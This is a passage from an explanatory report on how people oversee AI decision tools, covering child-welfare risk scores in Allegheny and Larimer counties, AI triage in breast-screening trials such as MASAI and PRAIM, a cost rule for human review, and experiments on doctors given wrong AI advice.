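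Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They treated these scores much like correct ones except in the top band, where they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports marked mandatory.

The screeners did take the tool into account. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45%, but for reports at the mandatory level it rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. This makes the result encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone noticed a wrong score. A screener could have reached the right decision by relying on the allegation and the original records, which were still correct, without giving the score much thought.

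The errors were also not random, since they depended partly on the family's history. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Reports scored too low were more likely to be investigated than correctly scored reports at the same true risk level. If screeners had only been correcting the error, the two groups should have been equally likely to be investigated, so the families scored too low were probably more worrying in other ways. The follow-up also found slight automation bias when closing a report needed a supervisor's approval. A false mandatory label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although this estimate is very imprecise.

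Many of the screeners at the time had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newcomers would do as well, and *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had done the job before the tool was introduced. This isn't necessarily worse, since most scores are sound and people can be too ready to overrule a tool (emergency dispatchers have ignored correct alerts). But the screeners who did well in 2017 may not show how their successors would handle the next fault.

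### Racial gaps with and without screeners

Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy based on the model alone, under which the county would have investigated every report that scored 15 or more. That policy would have led to investigations for 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the screeners' decisions was 9 points.

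The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and they published new figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The second row of this table is based on the same data but a stricter rule, under which the county would investigate only the reports the tool marked as mandatory.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
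|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Model alone, mandatory reports only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The first rule would have led to investigations of 59% of these children, while screeners investigated 47%, so the two aren't quite comparable. But the stricter rule would have led to investigations of only 27% and still left a wider gap than the screeners did.

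Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the model scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. One said that a poor family on welfare would score higher than a similar family with private insurance, who see private therapists. Another, whom GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes, thought that a ten-year-old prison sentence had nothing to do with what was happening in the home today. Black families tend to have more such records, so a screener who discounts old records will narrow the racial gap without trying to. One supervisor said that narrowing it was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did deliberately allow for bias in who gets reported. (These interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when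 the county was using a newer version of the model.)

A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, because one group of children may really be in more danger. The accuracy results are also inconclusive. The model alone was more accurate than the screeners in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). Both comparisons counted an investigation as right if the county later removed the child or somebody reported the child again within two months. These outcomes depend partly on the screening decision, and screeners said they were trying to judge whether the child was safe now rather than predict later events.

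It is also unclear whether introducing the tool changed the gap. In the corrected data, the gap narrowed from 7.8 points to 7.1, and Fogliato and colleagues found no significant effect. Allegheny County DHS prefers a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped develop the model. That study used reports unaffected by the tool as a comparison and estimated that the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. Researchers could not assign the tool at random in any of these studies.

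### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool, from the same group of developers, in Larimer County, Colorado. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For a random half of households, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, while for the other half they saw no score.

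Like the Pennsylvania model, this one relied mostly on a family's history with child protection and had no access to the new allegation. Given one child who later went into care and one who did not, the model scored the first child higher about 76% of the time. Children with a score of 20 had a 48% chance of removal, compared with 14% for those with a score of 15.

Teams of about five people met each weekday morning. Someone read the allegation aloud, then someone looked up the score, and the team discussed the case until they agreed. Their training included two examples of why they couldn't decide by the score alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history may score very high, but the county shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

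Children whose teams could see the score went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child from a base of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2% (p = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), though Grimon and Mills had specified only its components in advance. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals. The evidence for a benefit is decent but not overwhelming.

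The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring families more often. They seem to have chosen better which families to investigate among those with similar scores. Investigators, who normally didn't know the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. Children whose families the teams decided not to investigate also did better afterwards than equivalent children in the control group.

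Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation added. The teams' notes offer some support for this. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention what was new or had happened before, and more likely to mention siblings or custody. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the team noted uncertainty or talked for at least 15 minutes. Teams may also have considered whether another visit would help, since 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the past year.

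This explanation is plausible, but Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's history. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. They found that caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. This fits with the Colorado teams' refusal to follow scores mechanically, but it is harder to reconcile with a fall of a fifth in injuries, unless a score can improve a discussion without anyone remembering its influence.

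The trial compared teams with and without the score. It did not test letting the model decide alone, which would have been illegal. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the model would have done alone, but this estimate comes from a simulation using the trial data. The teams also discussed the score as a group and could choose whether to use it, so we can learn little from the trial about Allegheny County's preselected answers.

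### Records of danger or records of poverty

The screeners' complaint about public services is also outsiders' main objection. The county has data on families who use public clinics but not on those who pay for their own therapy. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports the argument that families in the system already face excessive surveillance, which then becomes part of tools like this one. There is a similar problem with using removal as a proxy for danger. As one screener pointed out, only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement raises the risk of removal.

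The county and the developers point out that the second version of the model, from November 2018, no longer used public benefits as a predictor. Even before that, receiving benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families, according to the county's published FAQ. But a supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that other records that often accompany poverty, such as public mental health care, could still raise the score.

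A better reply is that the scores also predict harm the agency doesn't record. The developers found that children with higher scores had more hospital admissions for injuries, and Grimon and Mills found the same pattern in Colorado across racial and income groups. This is good evidence that the scores partly measure danger. It doesn't show that a poor family and a rich family with the same score are equally dangerous for a child, which is what the objection is about.

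Allegheny County DHS also argues that the alternatives are worse. In California, researchers compared the 7% of children whom a similar model ranked as riskiest with an equally large group chosen using a checklist that caseworkers fill in by hand. Of the model's group, 74.9% later went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of the checklist group. The model was better at predicting foster care, but this won't do much to persuade critics who object to using foster care as the target.

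### Families who cannot contest a score

A risk score can contribute to a decision to investigate a family, but the family has no obvious way to dispute it. Allegheny County DHS explains how supervisors can override a score but describes no procedure for parents to see or challenge one. DHS also summarises discussion groups in which parents, lawyers and social workers wanted families to have more say in how the county uses such tools.

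The county responds that people make every decision and that the score is used only for the first one. Investigators don't see it when they assess the family, and it doesn't affect decisions to remove a child. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that the county also commissioned an ethical review before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who conducted the ethical review, argued that it is hard to object ethically to using the most accurate instrument available.

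These answers limit the harm but don't remove it, because an investigation can be frightening and intrusive. The faulty scores of 2016 and 2017 show how a right to see the data could help. Screeners saw only a number, so they were unlikely to notice that the software had replaced part of a family's history with zeros. A parent who could see the inputs might have spotted the error at once, although parents would have less reason to complain about errors that lowered their score. The hotline could hardly consult a family before deciding whether to investigate it, but it could let the family check the records afterwards.

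### The tool today

Allegheny County was still using the tool in April 2024, and an undated page on its DHS website also describes it as in use. The department planned to train new screeners in how the model works, tell screeners when their overrides tended to help or hurt, and perhaps replace the single score with several scores for different outcomes. The department also listed similar tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, including Larimer. According to Grimon and Mills, some states have held back from adopting such tools because of concerns about bias.

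## Breast screening: sorting scans by AI risk score

Breast screening programmes can usually find out whether their decisions were right, which child-protection hotlines often can't do. Biopsies confirm the cancers that screening catches, and cancer registries record many of the ones it misses. This makes breast screening a good place to measure what an AI system and a reviewer each contribute.

Screening programmes regularly invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each scan (double reading) and either clear the woman or recall her for more tests. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. In southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment, and either can refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting.

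Double reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. Over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of radiologists. Two radiologists also miss some cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening round. These "interval cancers" generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. When researchers re-examined the previous mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases.

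### How MASAI sorts scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which scans need a second radiologist. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a scan went through these steps:

1. A program called Transpara gave the scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that each score would cover about a tenth of all scans.
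2. Scans with a score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score, but first read the images without any marks on them.
4. If the score was 8, 9 or 10, the radiologist then switched on marks that showed where the program had found something suspicious. Each mark had its own score from 1 to 98. Scans with lower scores had no marks, since these might have distracted radiologists or caused false alarms.
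5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the scan to a consensus meeting. The program labelled the riskiest 1% of scans "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

If the program failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as usual. Radiologists made every decision, so they were still a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. The AI only changed how many of them read each scan.

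The marks were a second opinion for radiologists who had already looked at the scan, but radiologists saw the score before they looked. The researchers wanted the score to influence them. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less inclined to raise false alarms, and that a high one would make them less likely to miss a cancer.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the interval cancer figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

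| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
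| Specificity (share of women without cancer cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, the detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives and 44% fewer readings. This is a very good result, and because the trial was randomised, it is unlikely to be due to differences between the groups.

The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore passed, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduced interval cancers.

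The rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance could account for some of this difference. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening round, in which case the AI group benefited from earlier treatment. Some might never have caused harm, so treating them would not have helped those women. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that low-grade cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

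All the radiologists worked at one centre, most were experienced, and they used one AI program and one make of mammography machine. Later versions of the program may sort scans better. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10 with a newer version, compared with 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, the share stayed at about 45%, so more than half would still have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rules.

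### What the radiologists added

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, but the results by risk score give some idea of what the radiologists contributed. Lång and colleagues published these results for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column assumes that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues used to estimate the time saved.

| Risk score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found | Hours of reading per cancer found |
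|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 | about 100 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | about 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | about half an hour |

The program sorted the scans very well, but recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls instead of the actual 861. It would also have missed the 36 cancers that radiologists found among the lower scores. Recalling only the 490 women at extra high risk would have caught just 136 of the 244 known cancers.

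Radiologists also often overruled the program. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 189 of those 490 women, and 72% of the women they recalled had cancer. Some of the women they cleared may also have had cancer.

The radiologists also had information that the program lacked. Women can report symptoms such as a lump at screening, and radiologists sometimes recalled them for that reason even if the images looked fairly normal. Symptoms accounted for 26% of recalls among women with lower risk scores, from 1 to 9, compared with under 3% among those with a score of 10.

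### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist's verdict

In Germany's PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could read each scan in their usual software or in an AI-supported viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

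Vara's program labelled about 57% of scans "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" that stayed hidden while the radiologist read the scan. If the radiologist called the scan normal, the program showed a warning with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning. The remaining 42% or so had neither a label nor a warning.

In the AI group, radiologists saw the warning for 2,233 women and changed their assessment for 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. It is unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct, but follow-up over two to three years should help to show this.

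After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI support, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The adjustment matters a lot because radiologists chose which scans to read with AI support, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read all the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this partly because Vara's viewer at first had no synchronised zoom, which helps with suspicious scans, and partly because discussing a scan is easier if both radiologists have made their notes in the same software. The comparison group therefore ended up with a larger share of worrying scans.

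Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to deal with this. They gave the most weight to scans that could plausibly have been in either group, given the radiologists involved and whether the program had labelled the scan normal. Before the adjustment, detection was only about 8% higher in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0), and recalls were 16% higher (44.5 compared with 38.4), whereas after it recalls were slightly lower.

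The adjusted figures are probably closer to the truth. The researchers got similar results with several other methods, and a test with a sham intervention found almost no effect, as expected. But they could only adjust for what they had recorded. If radiologists also switched software for scans that looked difficult in ways the "normal" label didn't capture, the two groups would still differ. MASAI assigned the groups at random, so such differences should roughly cancel out even if nobody recorded them. PRAIM's advantage is its variety, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, compared with MASAI's 16 radiologists and one manufacturer. It is evidence that AI can help in ordinary practice, but I trust MASAI more on the size of the benefit.

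### Scans that no radiologist reads

If low-risk scans contain so few cancers, a programme could let the AI clear them. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with their data. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women whose scans the AI had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Letting the AI clear every scan it labelled normal would have missed those 20 cancers but spared the other 1,885 women a needless recall. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% less reading.

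A Spanish trial of 31,301 women has since tested the idea prospectively. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, compared standard double reading with a strategy in which radiologists did not read low-risk scans, using the same women's scans for both. Under the second strategy, the software labelled 19,917 scans normal and radiologists read only the other 36.4%, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

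Every scan in the trial also had a standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. This made the trial safer and let the researchers compare both strategies on the same women. But the trial couldn't show how radiologists would behave over several years if they saw only the riskier scans. A programme that adopted the strategy would also need a separate way to act on symptoms that women report, since a lump may not raise the score.

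Other programmes are more cautious. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 British sites in which AI replaces the second reader, leaving one radiologist for each scan. The Norwegian paper *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* treats one radiologist per scan as the largest reduction possible for now, given European guidelines on double reading and because the researchers understand the EU's AI Act to require people to oversee such decisions. They add that "overseen" still needs defining, and that it might eventually allow AI to read low-risk scans alone.

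The same study found that halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' overall workload. Reading a screening mammogram takes 30 to 60 seconds, and radiologists at these centres have plenty of other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to send a case to a person depends on how often the AI is wrong, how often the person is wrong, what an error costs and what the review costs. A simple rule is to review a case when:

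AI error rate × cost of an error > cost of review + (person's error rate × cost of an error)

Suppose an error costs 500, a review costs 10 and the person is wrong 2% of the time. With review, the expected cost is 10 + 0.02 × 500 = 20. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the expected cost of accepting its output without review is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so review is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time, that cost is only 15, and review wastes money even though the person is more accurate than the AI.

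Review breaks even at an AI error rate of 4%. In general, review is worthwhile when the AI's error rate exceeds the person's by more than the cost of review divided by the cost of an error, which here is 10 ÷ 500, or two percentage points. If an error cost 5,000 instead of 500, the required gap would shrink to 0.2 points, and an AI error rate of 3% would easily justify review.

The error rates have to be specific to the type of case. An AI system with a low average error rate may still be unreliable on a small group of cases, which is why scans are sorted by score. A radiologist's error rate can vary in the same way, because scans that are difficult for the software may also be difficult for a person.

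In screening, a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, so a programme would have to count the two separately. MASAI's figures still give a rough idea of the trade-off. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer they found. At the same speed, the second reading in ordinary double reading takes about 45 hours per extra cancer. So the only human reading of a low-risk scan found fewer cancers per hour than the second reading of an average scan, which European programmes already fund. However, the radiologists knew that these scores were low and may have looked less carefully, and the figure for double reading comes from an older meta-analysis. A programme could reasonably decide to spend 100 hours to find one cancer, but it might find more by using those hours elsewhere.

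The rule can fail if people apply it using a reviewer's error rate from working alone, because seeing the AI's answer can raise that rate. Wrong AI suggestions did so in one experiment with radiologists reading mammograms. In the first example, where the AI's error rate is 5%, review stops being worthwhile once the reviewer's error rate rises above 3%. At 4%, review costs 10 + 20 = 30, compared with 25 for accepting the AI's output unread.

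People's behaviour can also change after an organisation has done this calculation. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have become less careful, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. Patient mortality didn't change.

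The AI's error rate can differ between sites too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system, first on past scans from the UK's National Health Service and then live at 12 sites, where its results did not affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's thresholds. An organisation that relies on the rule therefore has to keep measuring both error rates.

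### Sharing a case or assigning it to one of them

The simple rule offers two choices, but a radiologist can also work without seeing the AI's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared all three arrangements in an experiment where 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether to also show them an AI system's predictions, the patient's history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI gave a probability for each condition, but it had been trained only on X-rays and couldn't use clues from the history. For instance, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a record of a persistent cough would make pus from pneumonia more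 likely.

The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve the participants' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, or when radiologists were unsure without it. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when radiologists were already highly confident that a condition was absent.

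Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, which is the opposite of automation bias. On its own, this would have reduced the benefit of the advice without making anyone less accurate. The more harmful mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray.

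Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. If the AI also gives 50% because of the same shadow, it has added no evidence, and the radiologist should stay at 50%. But if the radiologist treats the two judgements as separate evidence, each multiplies the odds of the condition by four, from 1:4 to 1:1 and then to 4:1. The radiologist ends up 80% sure because the same shadow was counted twice.

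For each case, the researchers then used the AI's prediction to work out which of the three options best balanced diagnostic errors against the radiologist's time. The best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. This is consistent with the pooled results of Vaccaro and colleagues, in which human-AI pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, showing them the prediction would have been the best option for many more cases, so training might change this result.

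Patient history did bring radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the expert standard, a small but statistically significant improvement. This may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the experts who set the standard had also read the history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured agreement with experts rather than whether patients had the condition.

AI support worked well in MASAI and PRAIM but not in this experiment, where the conditions were quite different. The participants had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, while radiologists in MASAI used the program for well over a year and learned from follow-up tests which recalled women had cancer. PRAIM's program also gave no output on scans in the uncertain middle range, where Agarwal and colleagues found that advice did harm. Nobody has tested whether withholding output on these scans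 explains the difference in results, but other designers could easily do the same.

The case for keeping a radiologist also depends on the AI still lacking the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues say that developers have left it out largely because privacy law and the work of cleaning records make it hard to obtain for training. If a hospital gave an AI system the same notes and test results the radiologist sees, the radiologist would lose part of their advantage, and the hospital would have to measure again which cases still needed a radiologist.

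## Doctors given wrong AI advice

A good AI system makes so few mistakes that it is hard to study how doctors handle them. Researchers therefore often give doctors advice that is deliberately wrong and count how many follow it. MASAI and PRAIM measured how well radiologists did with their software overall, while researchers can use planted errors to measure how often doctors catch a particular mistake. The drawback is that no real patient depends on the answer, and the doctors usually get far more bad advice than they would in a clinic.

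### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading what radiologists see, and this category helps decide what happens to the patient next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

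Radiologists at every level of experience did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The group sizes in this table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last two columns use the accuracy figures to show how often each group would be right overall if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the set of 40, or if 2% were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, 30% wrong | Overall, 2% wrong |
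|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion in the set of 40 would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower, and the very experienced radiologists scored about the same. All three groups made errors when the suggestion was wrong, but they also gave the wrong category to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion.

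The drop from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm, because it compares radiologists' accuracy on mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions, not their accuracy with and without AI. If inexperienced radiologists would get 60% right on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, has the missing comparison, because its nine readers looked at the same 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Wrong advice can therefore seriously mislead inexperienced readers, while experience seems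 to protect people more than the mammogram experiment suggests. But each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the mammogram experiment had only five very experienced radiologists.

The experiment's high error rate is another reason for caution. The table shows that if only 2% of suggestions were wrong, following them would barely affect a radiologist's overall accuracy, assuming radiologists follow rare errors as often as common ones. They might well follow rare errors more often, because a system that is nearly always right gives them less reason to be suspicious. Real systems may also err mostly on images that people find hard, whereas researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to any image. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how many patients a real system would harm.

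Wrong advice can also falsely reassure people. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the cancer. Like Skitka's students, they made errors of omission. Some had hardly looked at the cancer, which suggests that they weren't just deferring to the AI after careful thought.

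Automation bias in doctors may not depend much on whether they think the advice came from a machine. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaces a colleague's advice with software may therefore not be adding a new kind of risk, but one faulty program can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it.

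### An AI that gets worse

A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if a reliable system broke down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were more experienced doctors.

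The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had edited its answers. Over four blocks of ten recordings, it got nine right, then six, then five, then none. Each recording came with a visual display of the sound. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others gave their own answer first and could then revise it, an approach called cognitive forcing.

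Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake there meant agreeing with the AI. Participants therefore accepted about 42% of its wrong answers.

In every block, participants with the AI failed to meet one of the two standards of success. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which scored 90%. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people who hadn't yet seen its answer.

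Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Some of the others must have rejected many wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the system had a problem.

Judging first didn't help overall in this setting. In the last block, people who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Individual scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it, so the result is only weak evidence that cognitive forcing did harm. Other tests of judging first have had better results.

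In the last block, the group that judged first saw the same mismatched displays as the other participants, but their initial judgements were not significantly less accurate than in earlier blocks. Their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's answer. This suggests that the displays alone did not confuse participants enough to lower their scores, though they could still have made participants less confident and so more likely to accept the AI's answer.

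### Self-doubt as an explanation

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. As the AI got worse, it disagreed with them more often, and because they believed it was 96% accurate, they took the disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes.

The data don't support this account very well, though it is plausible. Participants rated their confidence and their trust in the AI on five-point scales. From the first block to the last, their confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell by 0.35 points and their trust fell by 0.37, so the two fell at about the same rate.

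The claim that confidence fell faster than trust is based on the 24 people who judged first, but their results don't show this. Their confidence before they saw the AI's answer had dropped significantly by the third block, while the drop in trust became significant only in the fourth. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, so the confidence averages contain less random noise and a drop of the same size would become statistically significant sooner. A proper test would compare the two declines directly. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

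Even if the explanation is right, the self-doubt was reasonable at first. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and is told the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about 22% of recordings, and the AI to be right in 86% of those disagreements. Deferring to the AI is then a reasonable choice given the information available, but that information was false.

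The doctor could have worked this out from the number of disagreements. With an AI that is always wrong, the same doctor would disagree with it on 80% of recordings instead of 22%. A rise that large means something has changed, though it doesn't show whether it was the doctor, the AI or the patients. Individual doctors may not keep count, but a hospital could record how often its doctors disagree with the software and investigate when the rate jumps. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot malfunctions than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

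### Learning from patients' outcomes

Participants in the heart-sound procedure were not told whether their answers were right, whereas doctors often find out what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that most of the 105 doctors they tested still believed the AI, even though patients' outcomes could have shown them it was faulty.

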